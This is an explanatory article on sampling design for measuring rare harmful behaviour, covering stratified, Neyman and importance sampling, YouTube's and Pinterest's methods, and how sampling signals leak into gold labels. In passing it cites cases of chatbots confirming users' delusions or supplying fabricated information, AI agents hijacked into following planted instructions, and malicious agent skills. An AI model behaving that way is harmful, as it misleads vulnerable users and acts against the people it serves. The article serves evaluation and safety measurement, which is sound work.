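# Oversampling rare harmful behaviour for evaluation while keeping the sampling signal out of the gold labels

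## Why random samples fail for rare harmful behaviour

Oversampling means choosing items for an evaluation so that something rare appears often enough to study. Evaluators of AI systems and online platforms use it for harmful behaviour, such as a chatbot confirming a user's delusion, an AI agent carrying out a stranger's planted instructions, or a video breaking a site's rules. These cases are a tiny share of what happens on a service, so a random sample will contain almost only harmless items. Evaluators therefore add items with a warning sign that is easy to detect, such as a keyword, a risky permission or a high score from an automatic classifier, and then decide separately whether each item is really harmful. If knowing about the sign influences that decision, the evaluation partly measures the sign instead of the harm.

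Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In 0.076% of them, about one in 1,300, they found what they call severe reality distortion potential, such as the AI confirming a delusional belief or supplying fabricated information. They calculate that a service with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a lower estimate of around 0.01% for ChatGPT messages that show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

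### Terms and metrics

The *population* is all the items an evaluator wants to draw conclusions about. The *target behaviour* is the harmful behaviour or content the evaluation is about. An item that has it is a positive, any other item is a negative, and *prevalence* is the share of the population that is positive. Prevalence depends on what the evaluator counts as one item. OpenAI gives 0.01% for messages but 0.07% for users active in a given week, since a few messages can be enough to count a user. Meta samples views of content on Facebook and Instagram, so a violating post that a million people see counts far more than one that nobody opens. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar choice at Pinterest.

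The worked examples from here on use an invented population of 1,000,000 items. Of these, 1,000 are positive, so the prevalence is 0.1%.

In a real population, nobody knows in advance which items are positive, so a reviewer, a panel or a language model with careful instructions has to read an item and decide. That reference judgement is the *gold label*, and it can be wrong. The *detector* is the classifier, scanner or AI judge being evaluated, and evaluators score it by comparing its output with the gold labels.

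Suppose reviewers label 100 items, 20 positive and 80 negative, and a detector flags 15 of the positives and 4 of the negatives. Its *recall*, the share of positives it flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its *false positive rate*, the share of negatives it flags, is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged items that are positive, is 15 out of 19, or 79%.

Most detectors produce a score and flag whatever is above a threshold, so all three figures change with the threshold. The *AUC* (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. For example, if two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and three negatives score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5. *Discrimination* is the general word for how well a detector separates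 positives from negatives.

Precision behaves differently from the other measures when positives become rare. Recall looks only at positives and the false positive rate only at negatives, so changing the proportions of the two leaves both alone. Precision mixes them. Put the same detector to work on the invented population and it flags 750 of the 1,000 positives, along with 5% of 999,000 negatives, which is 49,950 items. Precision falls from 79% to 1.5%. In general, with prevalence p, recall R and false positive rate F,

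precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, applied this formula to detectors that look for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector had a seemingly serviceable AUC of 0.879. When attacks made up 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, its precision was 0.0040, or one true alert in 250. They also audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that included both normal and positive samples, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and the problem of low precision is hardly noticeable at those rates.

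### The arithmetic of rarity

A reviewer who has time to label 1,000 items and draws them at random from the invented population will find one positive on average. The chance of finding none is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%.

A random sample with no harmful cases still suggests an upper limit on prevalence. If prevalence were 0.3%, a sample of 1,000 would contain no cases only about 5% of the time, so finding none makes a prevalence above 0.3% unlikely. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used this reasoning in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* to plan part of their search for flaws in the records of AI agents taking tests. They calculated that about 75 human-graded transcripts without a single violation would rule out a violation rate of 5% or more, if graders catch 80% of violations. Setting a limit like that takes few graded transcripts,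 but it doesn't help much in determining whether a harm affects one conversation in a thousand or one in five thousand.

For an actual estimate there is a handy rule in Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, an account of how YouTube measures the share of videos that break its guidelines: a relative error of at most 20% takes roughly 100 positive labels. The derivation is short. Label n random items from a population with prevalence p. The share of positives in the sample varies from one draw to the next with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and because p is tiny, 1 − p is close enough to 1 to drop. A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to each side, so its half-width is about

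1.96 × √(p/n).

Dobi and colleagues use the same approximation for planning at Pinterest. Dividing the half-width by p expresses it as a fraction of the estimate, 1.96/√(np), where np is the expected number of positives in the sample. Setting this fraction to 0.2 gives np = 96, so a half-width of 20% of the estimate requires about 100 expected positives.

When a behaviour is rare, the relative precision of a prevalence estimate depends on how many positives the sample contains, so labelling more items helps only by finding more positives. At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding 100 positives takes about 100,000 random labels, and even then the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08% to 0.12%.

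| Positives found | 95% interval, as a share of the estimate | Random labels at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ± 62% | 10,000 |
| 25 | ± 39% | 25,000 |
| 100 | ± 20% | 100,000 |
| 400 | ± 10% | 400,000 |

The formula is rough at the small counts in the top rows. One reviewer spending a minute per item would need about 42 working weeks to produce 100,000 labels. The same precision would take a million labels at the 0.01% rate that OpenAI estimated for messages. Liu reports that most uniform samples for YouTube's rarer policies contained no violating videos.

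Labelling errors distort measured prevalence more when a behaviour is rare, so sampling still matters even though a language model can read 100,000 items in a day. Dobi and colleagues consider a labeller with a false positive rate of just 0.1%. In the invented population, it would wrongly mark 999 of the 999,000 negatives. Even with perfect recall, half of its positives would be false and measured prevalence would be 0.2%, double the true rate. The same problem could affect the figures from Sharma and colleagues, because a language model rated their conversations. When they compared its ratings with human labels, more than 95% were within one severity level of the human's. On a four-level scale, that counts a "severe" rating for a moderate conversation as agreement, so the check leaves some doubt about a category as small as 0.076%.

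### Two questions, two kinds of sample

An evaluator may want to know how common the target behaviour is or how well a detector finds it. The 100-positives rule concerns the first question, prevalence. Estimating prevalence requires a sample with a known relation to the population, and random sampling is the simplest way to get one.

To measure recall, which is one part of discrimination, an evaluator needs many positives, but they can make up any share of the sample. With one positive, measured recall can only be 0% or 100%. With 100 positives and a true recall of 75%, the 95% interval is about 8.5 percentage points to each side, whether the sample has 100 negatives or 100,000. The positives must still resemble those in the population, and selecting them by a warning sign makes that uncertain. A set that is half positive can therefore work well for measuring recall, but using its share of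 positives as an estimate of prevalence would imply that half of all conversations are harmful.

Mohl and colleagues planned their labelling with separate calculations for the violation rate and for how reliably their scanners agree with human graders. The benchmark *RealCompanion* (2026), which tests memory in long companion chats, has one stratum sampled proportionally and another enriched with the cases of interest. According to its documentation, the enriched stratum provides statistical power but not an estimate of the rate.

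In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) built detectors for eight chatbot behaviours that may lead to psychological harm, such as claiming consciousness or encouraging the user to replace human relationships. Even with test prompts written to provoke the behaviours, only 2.7% of 373,873 labels were positive, partly because they scored each response for all eight. For human labelling, they chose a balanced, stratified set of 644 responses instead of a uniform random sample. This let them report a recall of 0.76 for their best detector, but they say the corpus is not for estimating how common the behaviours are in natural conversations.

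Labelling only what a detector flags is a common shortcut that leaves both questions largely unanswered. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan of 150,108 skills, which are add-on packages that give AI agents new abilities. The scanner flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 of them as malicious, a precision of 65%. Recall and the false positive rate are unknown because nobody reviewed the other 149,488 skills, and the 400 confirmed cases give only a minimum estimate of prevalence.

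### Using a warning sign to find positives

The way out is to make use of what is already known about each item. A *sampling signal* is a cheap observable feature that correlates with the target behaviour and helps decide which items get a label. Items with the same level of the signal form a *stratum*. In the invented population, a signal divides the items like this:

| Stratum | Items | Positives | Negatives | Share positive |
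|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-signal | 20,000 | 800 | 19,200 | 4% |
| Low-signal | 980,000 | 200 | 979,800 | 0.02% |
| Whole population | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |

These proportions are plausible. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 98,380 agent skills for suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords. The patterns matched 4,287 skills, or 4.4%. After running those in isolated environments and reviewing the ones that misbehaved, they confirmed 157 as malicious, 3.7% of the matches. These 157 correspond to the 800 in the table. They classified the remaining 94,093 skills as likely benign without testing them this way, so the number of malicious skills among them, which would correspond to the 200, is unknown.

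The evaluator sorts the population by the signal to find where positives are most common. One item in 25 is positive in the high-signal stratum, compared with one in 4,900 in the low-signal stratum. Collecting 100 positives therefore takes about 2,500 labels in the high-signal stratum but about 490,000 in the low-signal stratum.

Next the evaluator samples the high-signal stratum heavily and the low-signal one lightly, and records each item's chance of being sampled. The uneven rates supply the positives, and the recorded chances let the evaluator correct for the imbalance when estimating prevalence. The division of labels between strata is a design choice, but the low-signal share should not be zero. A fifth of the positives in the table carry no warning sign, and a detector that misses all of them could look perfect on a sample of only high-signal items. For scanners that report only what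 they detect, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) similarly recommends that reviewers also sample items the scanner did not flag.

Finally, reviewers label each item using only the item itself and a written definition of the target behaviour, not the signal. Of every 100 high-signal items, 96 are harmless, and a reviewer who treats the signal as evidence will label some of those harmful. Any detector that relies on the same signal would then score well against the gold labels even where the signal is wrong. At Pinterest, where a machine-learning model's risk score guides sampling, Dobi and colleagues write that the score serves "only to prioritize review and does not become a label".

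## How signals are turned into a sample

An evaluator who samples by strata still has to choose the signal and decide how many items to label in each stratum, and both choices affect what the sample can measure.

### The design, step by step

The evaluator has a budget of 2,000 labels for the invented population. Before anyone labels anything, the evaluator chooses a signal and fixes the rule that sorts items into strata. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues draw samples of an AI judge's ratings of search results for people to check, and they allow no changes to the strata once these are fixed.

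The evaluator then computes the signal for all 1,000,000 items, so it has to take little compute. A yes-or-no signal splits the items into two strata, here of 20,000 and 980,000. A numerical score can either be cut into bands or used to give every item its own weight, so that the chance of selection rises smoothly with the score. There should be few bands. Liu, describing YouTube's practice, cites textbook advice to use no more than six or seven and wants enough positives and negatives in each. Wide bands also mean that fewer videos change band when engineers retrain the classifier.

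The evaluator next sets the sampling rates. If the evaluator splits the budget equally, the sample includes 1,000 of the 20,000 high-signal items (one in 20) and 1,000 of the 980,000 low-signal items (one in 980). A program draws items at random within each stratum, so nobody's sense of what looks interesting affects the choice. Finally, the evaluator stores each item's inclusion probability. The sampling weights are 20 for high-signal items and 980 for low-signal items, and the evaluator can check them by confirming that they add up to 1,000,000, the total number of items, over the whole sample.

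To estimate prevalence, the evaluator adds up the weights of the positives and divides by the population size. A typical draw has 40 high-signal positives and no low-signal ones, so the estimate is 40 × 20 = 800 positives, or 0.08%. About 18% of draws include at least one low-signal positive. Each one adds 980 to the total, so a single one raises the estimate to 0.18%. Over many draws the estimates average 0.1%, the true figure, but a single estimate can be far from it.

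### Kinds of signal

Metadata rules use facts about an item that don't require reading it, such as where someone posted it or which permissions an add-on requests. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) gives the example of a type of violation that people see more often in Groups than in Feed, for which Meta would sample views in Groups at a higher rate. Such rules take almost no effort to apply, but they are coarse, since most posts in a troublesome group are likely to be harmless.

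Keyword lists flag items by their content. *Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes from electronic medical records* (Tan and Heagerty, 2019) uses keywords and diagnostic codes to choose patient records for clinicians to review. In the paper's example, 10% of patients have the condition, and the signal flags 40% of those patients and 5% of the rest. About 47% of flagged patients have the condition, compared with 6.6% of unflagged patients. Splitting 500 labels equally between the two groups yields 134 cases, while a random sample would need 1,340 labels to yield as many.

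A signal's specificity, the share of negatives that don't carry it, usually matters more for collecting positives than the share of positives that do. In the invented population, the signal appears on 80% of positives and 1.9% of negatives. If the evaluator adds keywords and the signal then appears on 90% of positives but 10% of negatives, the high-signal stratum grows to 100,800 items, of which only 0.9% are positive. Labelling 1,000 items from that stratum then finds about 9 positives instead of 40.

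Classifier scores carry more information because they are graded, but a score of 0.9 rarely means a 90% chance of harm. Liu explains that developers often train classifiers on data with extra positives, so the scores reflect the proportions in that data. A finer-grained score isn't always a better signal. Merlo and colleagues compared several signals for predicting where an AI judge's rating would be wrong. The rating itself did best, with a pseudo-R² (0 for no predictive value, 1 for perfect prediction) of 0.21 to 0.62 across three models and three datasets, compared with 0.03 to 0.26 for the probability that the model assigned to its rating. Stratified sampling cut the number of human labels they needed by up to 85%.

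Disagreement between judges instead identifies difficult items, which aren't necessarily harmful. For *AURA-Eval*, a test of whether AI agents notice risks, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) had people check 243 judgements from a panel of five AI judges, deliberately including unanimous, majority and split verdicts. The panel's leading verdict, where there was one, matched the human label in 76.5% of cases. Unanimous verdicts matched in 97.7%, so checking only those would have made the judges look almost perfect. Disagreement is therefore a good signal for auditing judges but a doubtful one for finding rare harm, because all five judges may give a blatant violation the same verdict.

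### Neyman allocation

The equal split above was a guess. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the split that gives the most precise estimate of a population average, and prevalence is an average of ones and zeros. Each stratum should get labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation, the typical spread of values within it. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, set out the rule for testing AI models. With n labels in total, stratum h gets

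n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_j S_j,

where N_h is the stratum's size, S_h its standard deviation, and the sum runs over all strata. For a yes-or-no label, S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the share of positives in the stratum. If every item in a stratum has the same label, one item is enough to learn it, and S_h is zero. The more mixed the stratum, the more labels it needs.

In the high-signal stratum, the standard deviation is √(0.04 × 0.96) = 0.196, and multiplying by the 20,000 items gives 3,919. The low-signal stratum has a standard deviation of only 0.0143 but contains 980,000 items, so the product is 13,999. The high-signal stratum therefore gets 3,919/17,918 of the budget, or 437 labels, and the low-signal stratum gets 1,563.

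The standard error of the prevalence estimate follows from the same quantities:

√(Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h),

where W_h is the stratum's share of the population, here 0.02 and 0.98. The table applies it to several ways of spending 2,000 labels.

| Labels, high-signal / low-signal | Expected positives | Standard error of prevalence, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the population | 2 | 0.071 |
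| 40 / 1,960 (proportional to size) | 2 | 0.070 |
| 437 / 1,563 (Neyman) | 18 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 / 1,000 (equal) | 40 | 0.046 |
| 1,900 / 100 | 76 | 0.140 |

The best split depends on the question. For prevalence, Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate, and it puts most labels where positives are very rare. Those labels are needed because uncertainty about the number of positives there (200 among 980,000 items) accounts for 78% of the variance even under the optimal split. The split in the last row yields the most positives but the worst prevalence estimate, which is twice as uncertain as one from a plain random sample.

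The uncertainty in a recall estimate depends on how many positives the sample contains. If a detector catches 75% of the high-signal positives, the 95% interval is about ±13 percentage points with the 40 positives from the equal split and ±20 points with the roughly 17 from the Neyman split. Neither sample is likely to contain any low-signal positives, so these figures describe recall only where the warning sign is present.

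The choice of signal also depends on the question. The broader keyword list cut the yield from 40 positives to 9, but it barely affects the precision of the prevalence estimate. When the Neyman allocation is recomputed for that list, the standard error is 0.042 points instead of 0.040. The broader list leaves fewer positives in the low-signal stratum, which nearly offsets the dilution of the high-signal stratum.

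In two studies, the sample is designed around the performance measure rather than prevalence. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, take the EU law's requirement to report "accuracy" to mean precision and recall. They show in simulations that stratifying with trained classifiers greatly reduces the labelling needed to estimate recall. Marchant (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, presents a method that takes the chosen performance measure as an input and adjusts the sampling rates as labels come in.

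Even with a good allocation, a standard error of 0.040 percentage points around a prevalence of 0.1% gives a 95% interval from about 0.02% to 0.18%. To get within 20% of the true figure, the evaluator would still need about 31,000 labels with Neyman allocation, compared with 96,000 with random sampling.

### Allocating without knowing the answer

Neyman's formula requires the share of positives in each stratum, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out. For this reason, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider the formula generally infeasible and allocate the sample in proportion to stratum size. Fogliato and colleagues prove that proportional allocation is at least as precise as random sampling when the strata are large, but that Neyman allocation can be less precise if the standard deviations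 are wrong.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) used an automatic judge's scores to predict the spread in each stratum and allocated labels accordingly, for 19 question-answering systems whose human labels they already had. Compared with proportional allocation, this lowered the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) for 13 systems and raised it for six. The changes ranged from a 49.5% decrease to a 71.7% increase.

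The worst case came from an overconfident judge. In the highest-scoring stratum of one system, the judge gave every answer a probability near 1 of being supported by its cited source, so the predicted spread was close to zero and the stratum's quota fell from 25 labels to five. People found support for only 77% of those answers. Making the judge's probabilities less extreme before using them lowered the error in 20 of the 27 configurations that Liu, Zou and colleagues tried.

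They recommend starting with proportional allocation. That advice suits their data, where the outcomes were human preferences and well-supported answers, but it doesn't apply to rare harm. In the invented population, proportional allocation puts 40 labels in the high-signal stratum and lowers the standard error only from 0.071 to 0.070. To reduce the error much, an evaluator of rare behaviour has to sample the strata unequally.

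One way to estimate the spread is to label a small pilot sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) takes ten items from each stratum and estimates the share of successes as (x + ½)/(10 + 1), where x is the number of successes. Without the added half, a stratum with no successes would have an estimated spread of zero and get no more labels. But ten items are far too few here, because the pilot has a 66% chance of finding no positives even in the high-signal stratum. Both strata would then have the same estimated spread, and 98% of the remaining labels would go to the low-signal one. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a related result by Cai and Rafi (2024) that noise from a small pilot can make estimated Neyman allocation less efficient than an equal split.

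The standard error changes little around the optimum. Any number of high-signal labels between 200 and 800 keeps it at or below about 0.043 points, so a rough guess from earlier rounds or a similar policy is good enough. The serious mistake is to put almost no labels in one of the strata.

### YouTube's importance sampling

Liu's 2019 account of YouTube applies the same idea to a classifier score. In importance sampling, the evaluator draws items from a deliberately skewed distribution, then corrects for the skew. Let p be a video's share of the population, measured in uploads or views, and q its probability of selection on each draw. Each violating video in the sample counts as p/q, and the average over the whole sample is an unbiased estimate of prevalence.

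The ideal q would pick only violating videos, but using it would require knowing which ones they are. The classifier supplies a substitute. Let g be the share of videos with a given score that break the rules. Liu shows that the variance is smallest when

q/p is proportional to √g.

The square root keeps the skew toward high-signal items moderate. In the invented population, a high-signal item is 196 times as likely to be positive as a low-signal one (4% against 0.0204%), but only 14 times as likely to enter the sample. Of the 2,000 labels, 444 go to high-signal items, almost the same as the 437 under Neyman allocation.

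YouTube also uses post-stratification, which computes the violation rate separately for each score band, using the number of videos actually sampled there, and combines the rates according to the bands' true sizes. With that method, the best sampling rate is proportional to √(g(1 − g)), the standard deviation in Neyman's formula. When violations are rare, 1 − g is nearly one, so this is close to √g, which is why the two rules nearly agree. They differ only in bands where violations are common. The √g rule keeps raising the sampling rate up to g = 1, while Neyman's rate peaks at g = 1/2 and then falls, because a band full of violations is as predictable as a band with none.

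The raw score isn't a probability, so YouTube can estimate g from past labelled samples, either by fitting a smooth curve or by counting violations in each score band. With post-stratification, the system more than tripled the number of positives in the sample and narrowed the confidence interval by over 30%.

### Pinterest's daily sample

The system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year builds on the same principles, with a weight for every item and a language model as the labeller. Dobi and colleagues measure the share of views that go to violating content, so the population for a day is every Pin that at least one person saw. Each Pin j gets the weight

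w_j = C_j^ν × (s_j^γ + ε),

where C_j is its number of views that day and s_j is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. Its probability on each draw is w_j divided by the sum of all the weights.

The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection. With both at zero, every Pin has about the same chance of selection. With ν = 1 and γ = 0, the chance is proportional to views, as in the sampling Facebook (2019) described. Pinterest sets both to 1. On views alone, a Pin with 1,000 views and a risk score of 0.1 is five times as likely to enter the sample as one with 200 views and a score of 0.9. With γ = 1, their weights are about 100 and 180, so the second Pin is nearly twice as likely to enter as the first.

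The small constant ε keeps every Pin's chance of being sampled above zero, however low its score. If a new Pin has no score yet, the system assigns it a substitute, such as the day's median, so that it can still be sampled.

Pinterest's sampling program needs only one pass through the tens of millions of Pins available on a given day. For each Pin, it generates a random number U between 0 and 1, computes −log(U)/w_j, where w_j is the Pin's weight, and keeps the m Pins with the lowest results. Pins with larger weights are therefore more likely to be selected. The program also stores the highest result it kept, τ, so that anyone can later recalculate a Pin's inclusion probability, which is approximately 1 − exp(−w_j τ).

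A language model, not the risk score, determines whether each sampled Pin violates the policy, using the content, the policy and a prompt. Dividing by the sampling probabilities then removes the bias towards risky Pins. The system also stores each sampled Pin's views by country, content age and part of the site, so the same sample can be used for all these breakdowns.

Dobi and colleagues compared this design in production with sampling by views alone, using the same number of labels. The share of positives in the sample was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times higher with this design in three policy areas. Pinterest keeps the absolute rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many positives the samples contained. A higher share of positives also doesn't by itself guarantee a better estimate.

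### Effective sample size and too much tilting

Unequal weights have a cost, which evaluators usually summarise as an *effective sample size*, the size of the equally weighted sample that would give about the same precision. The standard formula, from the statistician Leslie Kish, is

(Σw)² / Σw²,

with the sums running over the sampled items' weights. For equal weights it returns the actual number of items. For 2,000 labels on the invented population it gives 1,625 under Neyman allocation, 1,041 under the equal split, and 104 for the split of 1,900 and 100.

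Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it is accurate for quantities unrelated to the signal, such as the average length of a conversation. It underestimates the effective sample size for prevalence, because the signal is correlated with the harmful behaviour. The Neyman sample gives the same standard error for prevalence as about 6,200 labelled conversations drawn at random, and the equal split gives the same as about 4,700.

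A simulation by Dobi and colleagues shows both the benefit and the drawback of tilting a sample towards high risk scores. They created 300,000 items with 0.5% positives, a few very popular items, and a risk score that averaged 0.8 for positives and 0.2 for negatives. They then drew 500 samples of 10,000 labels each, and increased the exponent γ to strengthen the tilt.

| Exponent γ | Positives in sample | Width of 95% interval (no tilt = 100) | Effective sample size, share of labels |
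|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 54 | 43% |
| 2 | about 5% | about 46 | 8% |
| 4 | 20% | about 157 | 1% |

The interval narrows by almost half at γ = 1 and a little more at γ = 2, but at γ = 4 it is wider than with no tilt, even though a fifth of the sample is now positive. It widens because the weights become very unequal. If two equally popular items score 0.8 and 0.2, the first is four times as likely to enter the sample at γ = 1 and 256 times as likely at γ = 4. At γ = 4, a positive that scores 0.2 therefore counts as much as 256 positives that score 0.8, and the estimate depends on whether the sample happens to include a few of these low-scoring positives.

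For a new policy, Dobi and colleagues advise running γ = 0 and γ = 1 side by side for a few days, then choosing the lowest exponent that yields enough positives while keeping the effective sample size above a set minimum. For cases where the weights don't vary much, they also offer a planning formula that derives the interval's width from Kish's effective sample size. The formula would give the wrong width in this simulation, because an effective sample size of 43% implies an interval about 1.5 times as wide as without tilting, but the actual interval was 46% narrower.

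Kish's effective sample size can also stay nearly the same when estimates become less precise. Another simulation made the risk score worse at separating positives from negatives, as might happen when a classifier becomes outdated. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but the share of positives in the sample fell from 1.9% to 0.8% and the interval became 63% wider. The effective sample size barely changed, which is why Pinterest's dashboards show the number of positives next to it.

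Strata can limit the damage from a poor score. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combine stratified and score-based sampling by fixing the number of labels per stratum and sampling by score within each stratum. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, score-based sampling alone did no better than random sampling, with a relative efficiency of 0.92, while the combination reached 1.65. When the score was good, adding strata sometimes reduced efficiency. On handwritten digit images, score-based sampling alone reached 3.44 and the combination 2.20.

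### Why every item needs a chance

All these corrections divide by the inclusion probability, so none of them works for an item whose probability is zero. Such an item can't appear in the sample, and reweighting the other items can't make up for its absence.

Suppose the evaluator uses the signal as a hard filter and uses all 2,000 labels on high-signal items. The sample contains about 80 positives, and the estimate for the whole population is 0.08%, with a 95% interval from 0.063% to 0.097%, which excludes the true value of 0.1%. Labelling more high-signal items would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

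With only 2,000 labels, the filter would usually come closer to the truth than the Neyman sample. The filter's estimate has a fixed shortfall of 0.02 percentage points but very little random variation, so its typical error is 0.022 points. The Neyman sample is unbiased, but its typical error is 0.040 points. However, this comparison depends on the number of low-signal positives, which can't be learned from a filtered sample. If there were 2,000 of them instead of 200, the filter would give the same estimate.

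Sampling can also exclude content unintentionally. Liu describes how this can happen at YouTube when past samples guide new ones. If past samples from a low-scoring band contain no violations, estimating its violation rate by counting gives zero, and the √g rule then stops sampling it. No new evidence can correct the estimate, and people who upload violating videos have a reason to look for content that the classifier scores low.

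The remedy is *defensive importance sampling*, which draws part of the sample from the ordinary population distribution. Liu suggests drawing 10% to 50% of it this way. With 10%, about 200 of the 2,000 labels go to a random sample of the invented population, and roughly 196 of those are low-signal items. The 10% share also caps the weights at ten times their value in an ordinary random sample, so no labelled item can represent more than 5,000 items in the population.

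Items can also drop out after the sample is drawn. If reviewers start with the highest-scoring videos, perhaps to remove bad ones quickly, the missing verdicts at any moment are mostly for low-scoring videos. Post-stratification corrects for this as long as, among videos with the same score, violating ones are no more likely to lack a verdict than harmless ones.

Some exclusions are deliberate. Meta's prevalence figures cover parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, and they leave out private messages. This is a legitimate choice of population as long as readers don't assume the figures include private messages.

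The same gap appears when experts review only disputed labels. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for checking claims in AI-written research reports, experts re-examine a label whenever a new AI checker disagrees with it. Over four rounds, the experts' accuracy on hidden test claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. But they never review a wrong label if the checker agrees with it. Checking a small random sample of the undisputed labels would give an estimate of how many are wrong.

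Quotas are safe when the items that fill them are drawn at random rather than picked by hand. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), human experts checked an AI judge on items that a program drew at random, 15 from each of nine models, spread evenly over the judge's score levels. The study acknowledges that the resulting agreement figures describe that sample and not the raw output. Anyone who knows how many outputs each model has at each score level could still work out the weights. If a researcher had picked 15 telling examples per model by hand, there would be no selection probabilities to record, and the sample would not support reliable conclusions about the items left out.

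## How the signal gets into the labels and how it is kept out

Gold labels should correlate with the sampling signal, because the signal correlates with the harm. In the invented population, 4% of high-signal items are positive compared with 0.02% of low-signal items, and a perfect labeller would reproduce that gap. A problem arises when labellers make different mistakes in different strata, and a correlation between signal and labels is not by itself evidence of that.

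### What counts as leakage

*Signal leakage* occurs when an item's chance of getting a positive label depends on its stratum as well as on its true status:

P(positive label | truth, stratum) ≠ P(positive label | truth).

The bar means "given". Without leakage, a harmless item has the same risk of a wrong label in either stratum, and labellers miss the same share of harmful items in both.

Suppose two people label the 2,000 items of the equal split, which include about 960 high-signal negatives and 1,000 low-signal negatives. The first person wrongly marks 1% of the negatives in both groups as positive, about 20 items. The second wrongly marks 2% of the high-signal negatives and none of the low-signal ones, about 19 items. Their overall accuracy is nearly the same, but only the second person's labels have leakage. A detector that flags every high-signal item would agree with all 19 of the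 second person's mistakes and about half of the first person's.

Missed positives can also cause leakage. If a labeller reads high-signal items twice and skims the rest, they will catch a larger share of the harm in the high-signal stratum than elsewhere, and harm will look more closely tied to the signal than it is.

Error rates can also differ between strata even when nobody has seen the signal. If the signal is a list of violent words, the high-signal negatives include jokes, song lyrics and crime fiction, which are harder to judge than a request for a recipe. Labellers who know nothing about the sampling will still get more of them wrong. This is leakage under the definition, but hiding the stratum from labellers doesn't remove it.

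Machine-learning researchers more often use "leakage" to mean that test data has ended up in a model's training data, which gives the detector the answers in advance. Signal leakage alters the gold labels, so it can happen even if the test set is kept secret and the detector has never seen an item from it.

### Incorporation bias and review bias

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades. They compare a new test, the index test, with a reference standard, which corresponds to the gold label. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes two biases that can distort this comparison. In *incorporation bias*, the index test is part of the reference standard. For example, one study of scans for malfunctioning brain shunts used the clinical decision to revise the shunt as its reference standard, and clinicians often rely on the index test to make that decision. In *diagnostic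 review bias*, whoever interprets the reference standard already knows the index test result. A study comparing ultrasound with X-ray images of the veins gave no indication that anyone had examined the X-rays independently. Incorporation bias makes a test look more accurate than it is, and review bias tends to do the same by making the two results agree more often.

In the reverse case, called *test review bias*, the person interpreting the index test knows the truth. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* gives an example in which police officers had to identify the drug a person had taken. The researchers had told them beforehand which types of drug to expect, so the officers could rule out many wrong answers. This resembles testing a detector on its training data.

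The detector under evaluation often differs from the signal that selected the items, and research on newborn sepsis offers a close parallel. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviews 18 studies of a blood test called procalcitonin. In ten of them, the reference standard included an older comparison test such as C-reactive protein, which would favour any new test that tends to agree with the older one. Only two of the 18 reports mentioned masking. A 2026 review, *Systematic review and network meta-analysis of performance of the Sapporo criteria*, still found one study in which the index test had informed the reference standard and four that did not report whether blinding was maintained.

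### When the definition contains the signal

The signal gets into the labels most simply when it is written into the definition of harm. Suppose an evaluator oversamples agent skills that contain code for reading passwords, and the labelling instructions define a malicious skill as one that "accesses credentials without a clear need". Every password manager in the high-signal stratum becomes a borderline case, while a skill that quietly deletes files doesn't fit the definition.

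People who reuse a dataset can mistake the names of its strata for definitions. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety evaluation, reused a pool of harmful requests from an earlier study, along with four labels that had been used to stratify the sample. The labels looked like categories of harm, but most requests about copyright were labelled as physical harm. The new study kept the sample unchanged, reported results by the original datasets' categories instead, and archived both sets of labels.

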